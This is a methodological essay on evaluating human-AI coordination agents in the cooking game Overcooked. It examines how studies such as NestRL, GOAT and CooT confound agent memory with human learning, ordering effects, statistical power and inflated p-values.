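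The flat curve also does not rule out accommodation, since people may have learned NestRL's habits faster than PACE's. In the simulated games, NestRL typically picked up its first ingredient on the fourth of 40 steps. A participant who has clashed with it once or twice can learn to wait to see which ingredient it picks up, then fetch the one that goes with it. Success would then rise even if NestRL's memory had no effect.

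People have much less to learn when the agent waits for them. Agents trained only with the scripted cooks led in 23% to 46% of simulated episodes, though these figures exclude PACE. With simulated partners that had learned to follow, the success rate was 82% for NestRL and 56% for PACE, and the rates with people were close to these. This is weak evidence that people followed NestRL too.

Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 versus 2.56 out of 7, p = 0.018), but such ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

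The misleading instruction that every round had a new partner also makes the slopes harder to interpret. Each slope combines a person's two rounds with one agent, so it may include two separate attempts to get used to that agent. The slope would be steeper for whichever agent is easier to figure out.

The second round with NestRL could still be informative. If the researchers cleared the agent's memory between rounds, as they did for a language model in their simulated tests, the second round paired an agent that remembered nothing with a person who had already played five episodes with it. If success started near the level where the first round ended, the person's learning would explain most of the rise. If it fell back to the original level, we could not tell why, because the person may also have started afresh. Telling people truthfully that they were meeting the same partner again would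 have made the result easier to interpret.

Simulated tests can have this problem too. Biswas and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-6.1 in the kitchen, with partners who could each make only two of six salads. Its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth. They conclude that the model learned which salads its partner could make, which probably explains much of the rise. But the simulated partners also kept a history of the round, so they may have adjusted too. The researchers could settle the question by clearing the partner's history before each episode and keeping the model's, which nobody can do with a human partner.

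### Calling the second game "after adaptation"

An older Overcooked study made the same assumption when labelling its scores. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) trained agents on recordings of people playing together. After each game, the agents updated their model of the current partner from that person's moves. Fifty people each played ten 40-second games in Counter Circuit, two with each of five such agents, in random order. The researchers labelled the score from the first game with an agent "before adapt" and the second "after adapt".

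The person had also changed by the second game with an agent. Participants had read instructions, watched a video and passed a three-question quiz, but the paper describes no practice games, so many were probably still learning the controls. The paper doesn't make clear whether people went through the whole list of agents twice or played twice in a row with each one. The second game with an agent came five games after the first on average in the former case, and one game after it in the latter. Either way, people had more practice by then and already knew something about the agent.

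The agent that Shih and colleagues proposed averaged 26 points in its second game, significantly more than each of the other four. General practice probably does not explain this lead, because it should have helped all five agents about equally. But people may have found this agent easier to learn than the others, and comparing second games does not show how much any agent gained from its updates.

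The researchers also paired each agent with fixed imitations of human players, so that only the agent could learn, and averaged the scores over the five standard layouts. Their agent's score rose from 21 points before adapting to 24 after, with a margin of 2 on each figure, while one rival's score fell from 23 to 21. A gain of 3 points is one extra soup in about seven games, and it could easily be noise. We cannot subtract this gain from the rise with people, because the human games used only one of the layouts. Still, such a small gain gives little reason to attribute a large rise with people to the agent's learning.

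A copy of the same agent that skipped its update would have been a better control. If half the participants had played their second game with that copy, the difference between the two groups would have measured the effect of the update.

### Tests that stop one side from learning

**Clearing the agent's memory** is the most direct test. The researcher randomly assigns each person to one of two versions of the same agent, one that keeps its memory between episodes and one that starts every episode with an empty memory. Both versions play the first episode identically, so any later difference between the groups, apart from chance, comes from the memory. Each person should play with only one version, because what they learn about one will help them with the other.

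Clearing the agent's memory from the start for one group is better than clearing it for everyone after practice. People who have got used to the adapted agent would suddenly face its original behaviour, and part of the fall in their scores would come from habits that no longer fit.

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with chatbots that help users solve problems. They tested the same language models with and without a memory, using 100 simulated users who each had three fixed preferences, such as wanting short answers. Since the preferences never changed, the users' learning could not explain the benefit of memory. One small model did about 1% worse with memory at first, but about 3.4% better after the researchers trained it to take better notes. They also had 19 people work with an agent over three sessions. A comparison without memory matters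 more with people, because people can learn how to phrase a request.

The NestRL paper includes a similar pair among its comparison agents in Overcooked. LiAM forgets everything after each episode, while LiAMx remembers the whole round. When both trained with partners that adapt, LiAMx succeeded in 92% of episodes and LiAM in 70%. When both trained with the scripted cooks, LiAMx did worse, at 35% compared with 50%. The agents were trained separately, so this comparison isolates the effect of memory less cleanly than clearing one agent's memory would. But it suggests that an agent with a memory may not use it well.

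**Switching to an unfamiliar agent** after practice shows how much of the person's learning is general skill. The unfamiliar agent may be easier or harder to work with than the original, so scores with it need their own baseline. Half the participants can work with it at the start of the session, and half after several episodes with the original agent. The difference between the two groups' scores with the unfamiliar agent shows how much practice helps with a new partner. This difference will underestimate general skill if habits learned with the original agent get in the way.

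**Pairing practised people with an agent that is new to them** measures how much general skill helps with the agent under study. One group practises with a variety of other partners before meeting the agent, and researchers compare their first episode with it to that of beginners. The switch test can only infer this benefit from results with a different agent.

**Fixed simulated partners** cannot learn, so any improvement in performance with them must come from the agent. They are easy to run, and every study of an agent with memory should probably include them. But an agent can do well with a fixed partner and badly with one that adapts to it. The comparison agents in the NestRL paper succeeded in about 95% of episodes with the scripted cooks, but in only 35% to 56% with adaptive partners. Improvement with fixed partners therefore shows that the agent can adapt, but not that it adapted when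 working with people.

Logs of who did what can show changes that don't appear in the team score. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, for instance, people's share of the deliveries grew while the team's score stayed flat. For NestRL, the researchers could count who commits to a salad first. If people wait longer for NestRL to choose as a round goes on, they are learning to follow. If NestRL increasingly opens with the salad that the person chose in the previous episode, the agent is adapting. Biswas and colleagues already counted this for the simulated games, so the same code might work on the human ones.

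Researchers can also use the logs to run a test without new participants. They take the situations recorded in the fifth episode and calculate what the agent would have done in each, once with its real memory and once with an empty one. If the choices are nearly always the same, memory cannot explain much of the rise. If they differ, memory may have helped, but the choices made with it are not necessarily better.

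### Splitting a rise of three dishes

Some of these tests can be combined. In this invented example, a group of beginners goes straight to an unfamiliar agent, C, while everyone else plays five episodes with agent B. Afterward, the people who played with the version of B that forgets play one episode with C.

| Comparison | Starting score | Score after practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps its memory | 4 | 7 | 3 |
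| B's memory is empty in every episode | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C, with beginners and then with practised people | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The gain is 3 dishes with B and 2 with the forgetful version of B, so the agent's memory accounts for 3 − 2 = 1 dish. The other 2 dishes come from human learning, since the forgetful version cannot improve. Of these, 0.5 carries over to an agent people have never met, so it is general skill. The remaining 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 dishes come from accommodation to B.

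A paper that showed only the first row might credit B with the whole 3 dishes, three times what its memory actually added.

The last part of the split assumes that general skill helps as much with C as with B. Suppose general skill adds 1 dish with either agent, but people pick up a habit from B that reduces their gain with C by half a dish. The gain with C is still 0.5, so the calculation understates general skill by half a dish and overstates accommodation by the same amount. Testing people with several unfamiliar agents would make the result depend less on how habits learned with B affect play with any one of them.

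The split also needs a lot of people. With the standard deviations used earlier (3 dishes between people and 2 between episodes), each person's gain from the first episode to the fifth has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. If N people are divided equally between the two versions of B, the difference between their average gains has variance

8/(N/2) + 8/(N/2) = 32/N.

Detecting a difference of 1 dish with 80% power takes about 251 people (2.80² × 32). Detecting the half-dish gain with C, which compares separate groups on one episode each, takes 1,631. A study with 25 participants, like NestRL's, could detect only a very large effect of memory in this way. Averaging over several late episodes would reduce the number of participants needed, as would choosing a task where luck matters less.

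### Why there may be no single correct split

The calculation adds the contributions of the agent's memory and the person's learning as if they were separate, but they may not be. Suppose we could also measure how well B does when it remembers a person who has not yet learned anything.

| | B has an empty memory | B remembers the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person is new to B | 4 | 4.5 |
| Person has practised with B | 6 | 7 |

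The agent's memory adds 0.5 dishes with a new person and 1 with a practised one. The person's learning adds 2 dishes with a forgetful agent and 2.5 with one that remembers. Together they add 3 dishes, but half a dish appears only when both sides have learned, and it cannot be assigned to either one from the data. A common convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. It gives 0.75 dishes to memory and 2.25 to the person's learning. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it doesn't establish how much of the rise each one caused.

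The top right cell is also hard to fill because an agent cannot normally remember someone who has never played with it. Researchers could load a memory recorded with another participant who plays similarly, but this is only an approximation.

The pair can do worse when both adjust than when only one does. Suppose the person starts by making tomato salad and the agent starts with onion. They succeed in the next episode if only one of them switches, but fail again if both do. Clearing the agent's memory would then raise the score with a person who switches and lower it with a person who keeps making tomato salad, so whether memory helps or hurts depends on the partner.

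*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares a robot that always helped with the user's preferred goal to one that also estimated how willing the user was to change goals. Teams did better with the second robot because many users adapted to it, and trust ratings for the two robots were comparable. The improvement depended on both the robot and the people, since the robot had to suggest a better goal and users had to be willing to switch to it.

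The same problem arises with brain-computer interfaces, where users learn to move a cursor or a robotic arm with their brain activity while a program called a decoder learns to interpret that activity. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography and intracortical microelectrode arrays* describes a procedure in which the two take turns. The researchers kept the decoder constant for about 15 minutes while the user learned, then asked the user to behave consistently for another 15 while they collected data to recalibrate the decoder. An Overcooked study could alternate in the same way, but only the agent can be kept constant, because people will probably keep learning even when they try to behave consistently.

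Changing the agent can also change what the person learns. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while adjusting it occasionally produces signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder. In Overcooked, people may find a forgetful agent easier to learn because it stays the same. If so, the 2-dish gain with the forgetful version of B would overstate what people learned with the version that remembers.

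The comparison between the two versions of B is still valid. Giving B a memory raised the fifth-episode score by 1 dish for people who had played with it from the start, regardless of how the agent and the person influenced each other. Researchers can report this effect with confidence and present any further split between agent and person as an estimate that depends on assumptions.

### Counting actions that depend on the partner

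A team can also score well without much teamwork. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose measuring cooperation by how often one player's action enables a later action by the other. They call such a pair an interdependence. If a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up, the person is the giver and the agent is the receiver.

The pair counts as constructive if it meets two conditions. First, the object must contribute to the goal, so the onion must end up in a soup that the team delivers. Second, the exchange must not be circular, meaning that the giver does not get the onion back unchanged and the receiver has not held it in the same state before. The researchers also record each action that could have started such an exchange and whether the partner took it up.

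They tested agents trained with COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP in Forced Coordination, which requires cooperation, and in Counter Circuit, which does not. After a five-person pilot, 31 students took part in the final study. The extended version of the paper, *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), adds that participants played a trial round with a scripted agent and then 16 test rounds.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive pairs | Human attempts ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive pairs | Human attempts ignored |
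|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The number of constructive pairs correlated strongly with the score in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The paper concludes that the score is a reasonable guide to cooperation only where the task requires it.

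The strong correlation is less informative than it looks. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. At 20 points a soup, the averages for all four agents come to almost exactly four constructive pairs per soup, so the measure adds almost no information beyond the average score. It adds more in Counter Circuit, where teams with COLE served nearly four soups a game but had only about one constructive pair for every two soups. Most of their soups therefore came from people and agents working in parallel.

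A test with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit shows more clearly what the agents do. The partner kept putting onions on the middle counter for the agent to use. MEP failed to pick up the onion 76% of the time and COLE 89%, while HSP and FCP never picked one up and scored nothing. The partner never changed its behaviour, so human learning cannot explain these failures.

"Ignored" is a slightly harsh word for the human games. A person may put an onion down just to free their hands, and an agent that is already carrying one may do better to leave it there. The extended version acknowledges that not every participant wanted to use the cooperative strategy.

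Participants did not seem to notice how rarely the agents responded. In Counter Circuit, their average agreement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together was 3.33 out of 5. The paper reports that this is significantly above the neutral score of 3 (p = 0.0027), but the test treats 169 answers as independent when they came from a few dozen people at most. The rating still seems high for agents that left 70% to 98% of the onions and dishes where people had put them.

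The measure records who gave and who received, which is its most useful feature for separating the agent's contribution from the person's. The published averages combine all the rounds, but researchers could calculate them separately for each episode with an agent. If people stop offering onions to an agent that never takes them, they have adapted to it. If the share of their offers that succeed rises with an agent that has a memory, but not with the same agent after its memory has been cleared, the agent has probably learned to use the offers.

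The measure covers only exchanges of objects, so it would miss cooks learning to stay out of each other's way. Participants in the COLE study, for example, probably learned which way MEP walked round the ring. A log of collisions and waiting times would capture this learning.

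## Checking a published comparison of diversity methods

Readers of a published comparison can often use the methods section, appendix and chart of mean scores to work out which score the researchers compared, and what besides diversity training could have produced the difference. They usually don't have the game logs needed to count collisions or shared onions.

### Seven things to look up

The order matters, because the claim determines which of the later problems are serious.

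1. Find the claim about people, which may be narrower than the abstract suggests. A claim about unfamiliar partners needs first-contact scores. A claim that an agent adapts needs scores from several points in time.

2. Count the episodes per agent and per person. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, tested an agent called GOAT by having people play six rounds, each with a different agent, so exposure was always 0. The count can take some arithmetic. Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PECAN*, had people play eight one-minute rounds on each of five layouts, or 40 games. If people split these evenly between the two agents tested, they played 20 games with each. Lou and colleagues call this zero-shot, though only the first game with an agent is a first contact.

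3. Find out how the researchers assigned the order of agents, and of layouts if there were several. Also check that every agent had a place in that order. Lou and colleagues tested only PECAN and MEP themselves and took the human scores of older agents from the MEP paper. Different people produced those scores, so no ordering of the new sessions could make that comparison fair.

4. See what practice people had, with whom, and in which kitchen.

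5. Look for scores by position and exposure. A bar chart with one mean per agent hides both.

6. Check what the statistical test counted as one observation. Forty people who each play once with an agent supply 40 scores for it. If the test seems to rest on hundreds, it has counted something else.

7. Ask whether the agents differ only in their diversity objective, or also in architecture, memory, speed or training layouts.

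### When the agents differ in more than diversity

PECAN's practice partners are random blends of MEP agents, which adds diversity. But PECAN also uses its past games with a partner to judge that partner's skill, which MEP doesn't do. In tests with a human proxy, PECAN without either addition did no better than MEP. PECAN's lead with people therefore can't be credited to partner diversity alone.

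*CooT* has a similar problem. The CooT agent learned by imitation from games played by partners of the MEP and HSP kind, while the MEP and HSP agents learned by trial and error. *CooT* attributes its gains mainly to how the agent learns, not to better practice partners.

Speed matters because an agent that acts more often can carry more onions, whatever partners it trained with. The game in the TALENTS study runs at ten steps a second, but people manage only three or four actions a second. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the researchers explain that they slowed the agents to match and acknowledge that this may have hurt the agents' long-term planning.

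The methods' training layouts differ most in the CECP study. FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE trained separately on each test kitchen, while CECP trained on none of them, so familiarity with the kitchen can't explain CECP's lead. But unlike the others, CECP also learned to predict the next state of the game.

CECP's partners were not unusually diverse either. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measures how much the partners in a population differ in their action probabilities in the same situation, where 0 means they are identical. The average was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. If this measure captures the right kind of diversity, CECP must have won for a reason other than partner diversity.

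You, Ha and colleagues (2025) make a much cleaner comparison in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Their method chooses the agent's next practice kitchen and partner from generated kitchens and partners, picking combinations where the team scores badly. A rival, MAESTRO, picks by an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible play. Both methods use eight partners and store 1,000 kitchens for each, so the main difference is the rule for choosing. The other two rivals train by self-play and also differ in their partners.

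In tests with 20 students, the new method scored highest in every test kitchen except the hardest. You et al. do not report the order in which students played with the agents, how many games they played with each, or whether they practiced first, so we can't tell whether some agents were paired with more experienced players than others.

### Ten studies side by side

The table lists each study by the agent it introduced, except the study by You and colleagues, whose method has no short name. Any mean or slope in the last column describes the main result with people.

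| Study | People | Agents per person | Episodes per agent | Order of agents | Practice | Position or exposure effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 114 | 20, from five methods | 1 | Random | One game alone | Mean over all games |
| CoMeDi | 25 | 4 | 2 | Random | Two games alone in each kitchen | Mean per layout |
| COLE | 130 | 2 | 5, one per layout | Random on each layout | Games with a human proxy | Mean per layout |
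| PECAN | 15 | 2 tested | Not reported (40 games in all) | Not reported | Dummy agent in a demo kitchen | Not reported |
| TALENTS | 119 | 3 | 1 | Random | Tutorial alone | Not reported |
| GOAT | 40 | 6 | 1 | Random | Not reported | Not reported |
| You and colleagues | 20 | 4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| CooT | 36 | 4 | 8 in a row | Random | Unscored warm-up | Mean over eight games |
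| NestRL | 25 | 2 | 10 | Four rounds, two per agent | Three rounds with rule-based agents | Slope over five episodes |
| CECP | 73 | 6 | 1 | Random | Tutorial round | Not reported |

Seven of the ten studies used random order. In four, people played only once with each agent, and in two they played eight or ten times. Only NestRL's main result shows scores over successive games with the same agent, and none of the main results separates scores by position.

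The pattern may not hold beyond these ten studies, which are a tiny and unsystematic selection. According to the CECP paper, more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination have used Overcooked.

The TALENTS, GOAT and CECP studies could easily fill some of the gaps by reporting each agent's mean score by position. This would require no new data, because the studies recorded who played with which agent in which round.

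### Working through the GOAT study

GOAT stands for Generative Online Adversarial Training. Chaudhary and colleagues first trained a generative model on recorded games between MEP agents. Given a list of 16 numbers, the model plays like one particular kind of partner, and a different list gives a different partner. A second program, the adversary, then searches for lists that produce difficult partners for the agent in training. It tries to maximise

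regret = V(P, P) − V(P, C),

where V(P, P) is the score when partner P plays with a copy of itself and V(P, C) is its score with the agent C. A partner that stands in a corner all game scores nothing with anyone, so its regret is zero and the adversary has no reason to choose it. The adversary looks for partners who can cook well, but not yet with C. It cannot alter the generative model, which keeps it from teaching partners to sabotage the game.

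The researchers claim that GOAT works better with new people than five other agents: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, GAMMA, and an agent trained with a model of human play. They tested it in Counter Circuit and in Multi-Strategy Counter, a harder version where soups can contain tomatoes as well as onions. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's or MEP's.

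Forty people each played six rounds, one with each type of agent, in random order. For each round, the software randomly picked one of five copies of that agent, each trained from a different random seed. Chaudhary and colleagues do not report how much practice people had or how many played in each kitchen. If half played in each, each type of agent has about 20 scores per kitchen.

The most important comparison is between GOAT and GAMMA, whose agents differ in little besides their practice partners. Both methods use networks with the same structure and train with partners from a generative model built on MEP agents. GAMMA draws the lists of numbers at random, while GOAT searches for difficult ones. GOAT's lead over GAMMA is therefore fairly good evidence about the search, if the lead is reliable. Its lead over MEP is harder to interpret because GOAT adds both the generative model and the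 search.

### P-values that are too small

GOAT fails the sixth check. Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for its comparison with CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter. Even if all 40 people had played in that kitchen, a t-test on 40 scores per agent could give this value only if the two means were nearly 400 standard deviations apart. If they were two standard deviations apart, already a very large gap, the test would need about 600 scores per agent to give the same value.

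The study as described produced 240 games. The test may have treated many moments within a game as separate observations, or it may have included games that the paper does not describe. In either case, the p-values are not a reliable guide to how GOAT would do with another 40 people.

GOAT may still be better. With 20 people in the kitchen and the standard deviations from earlier examples, a paired analysis gives the difference between two agents a standard error of √(8/20), or 0.63 dishes. At the paper's significance threshold of 0.005, which corrects for ten comparisons, such a study would reliably detect a lead of about 2.3 dishes. A 38% lead is that large if teams with the previous best agent served at least six dishes.

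Differences between separately trained copies of the same method make the result less certain. If the copies of each method vary with a standard deviation of 1 dish, having only five of each raises the standard error from 0.63 to 0.89 dishes.

### What the GOAT data could still settle

The design can support a claim about one game with an agent, averaged over people who have already played up to five games with other agents. No reanalysis of the data can show whether GOAT would keep its lead after people got used to GAMMA.

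It also leaves the Counter Circuit result open. Chaudhary and colleagues call GOAT "statistically equivalent" to GAMMA and MEP there, and suggest that all three play almost as well as is possible in that kitchen. They may be right, but a non-significant difference does not show that the agents are equal. With 20 people, a 95% interval would extend about 1.3 dishes on either side of the estimate, so GOAT could be a dish better or worse.

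The researchers link to further experimental data on their website. If the data include a score for every round, a reanalysis could settle several questions:

- A paired comparison with one score per person and agent would show how reliable the 38% lead is. It should include a term for training copy.
- An interval for the difference in Counter Circuit would show which gaps between GOAT and GAMMA the data rule out. If the scores with both agents also bunched together just below the highest score anyone reached, that would support the explanation that the kitchen limits them.
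- Mean scores by round would show how much people improved during the session.
- Each type of agent came just before another in about 33 rounds. A term for the previous agent could reveal a large carryover effect, though probably not a small one.

Analysing only people's first games would not help much, because about seven people started with each type of agent, and they may have been spread over two kitchens.

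### Why one game and eight games can favour different agents

Two studies can find different winners among the same agents if one gives people a single game with each agent, as in the GOAT study, and the other gives them eight in a row, as in the CooT study. In the earlier example of agents A and B, this happened because people learned A's habits. The agent's memory can have the same effect.

Agent N has no memory and its team scores 60 points in every game. Agent M remembers past games with the same person. Its team scores 50 points in the first game, gains 4 points in each of the next five, and then stays at 70. For simplicity, the person in this example learns nothing.

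The one-game study correctly finds N ahead by 10 points. Over eight games, M's scores add up to 500, an average of 62.5, so the other study is also correct in finding M ahead by 2.5 points.

CooT starts with an empty memory with each new partner and adds to it only after a complete game. In a one-game study, it would therefore play without the information it was designed to use. An eight-game study gives it that information, but also gives people time to learn its habits.

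PACE, another agent with a memory, may have scored lower because the test was short. In the TALENTS paper's simulated games, PACE averaged 313 points and TALENTS averaged 606. The paper attributes this to PACE adapting between episodes but playing only one, whereas TALENTS adapts within an episode. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because PACE improved only slightly over 50 episodes in CooT's simulated tests. More games would test such an agent more fairly, but might not change the result.

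When two papers disagree, it is worth comparing the number of games per agent and the kitchens used before deciding that one of them made a mistake. For example, MEP matched GOAT in Counter Circuit and trailed CooT by 10.5 points in Coordination Ring, but these results do not conflict because they come from different kitchens.

### How far random order protects the comparison

Chaudhary and colleagues say they randomised the agents "to minimize trends due to gameplay order". They could fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that practice therefore favours no agent on average, so the comparison of means is sound even without scores for each position in the playing order.

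This defence is right for general practice at the game, and an ordinary confidence interval already allows for some agents coming late by chance. If practice adds half a dish per game, the difference between a person's scores with two of the six agents varies more, because the agents come at different points in the session. The variance of that difference rises from 8 to 9.75, which makes the confidence interval about 10% wider.

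The defence is weaker for unequal carryover, which random order does not cancel. If a habit learned with agent X lowers the next agent's score by one dish, X gains an unfair advantage of half a dish on average in a two-agent study, but only about 0.17 dishes with six agents, as in the GOAT study. If the habit lasted for the rest of the session, it would lower every other agent's score whenever that agent came after X, which is half the time, so the advantage would again be half a dish.

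Even when the order is random, the study estimates GOAT's average lead across all positions in that order. On average, people had played 2.5 games with other agents before they met any given one. If GOAT's lead is larger with beginners than with experienced players, or depends on which agents people have just played with, the average will be correct for this study but may be wrong for someone who plays with GOAT first.
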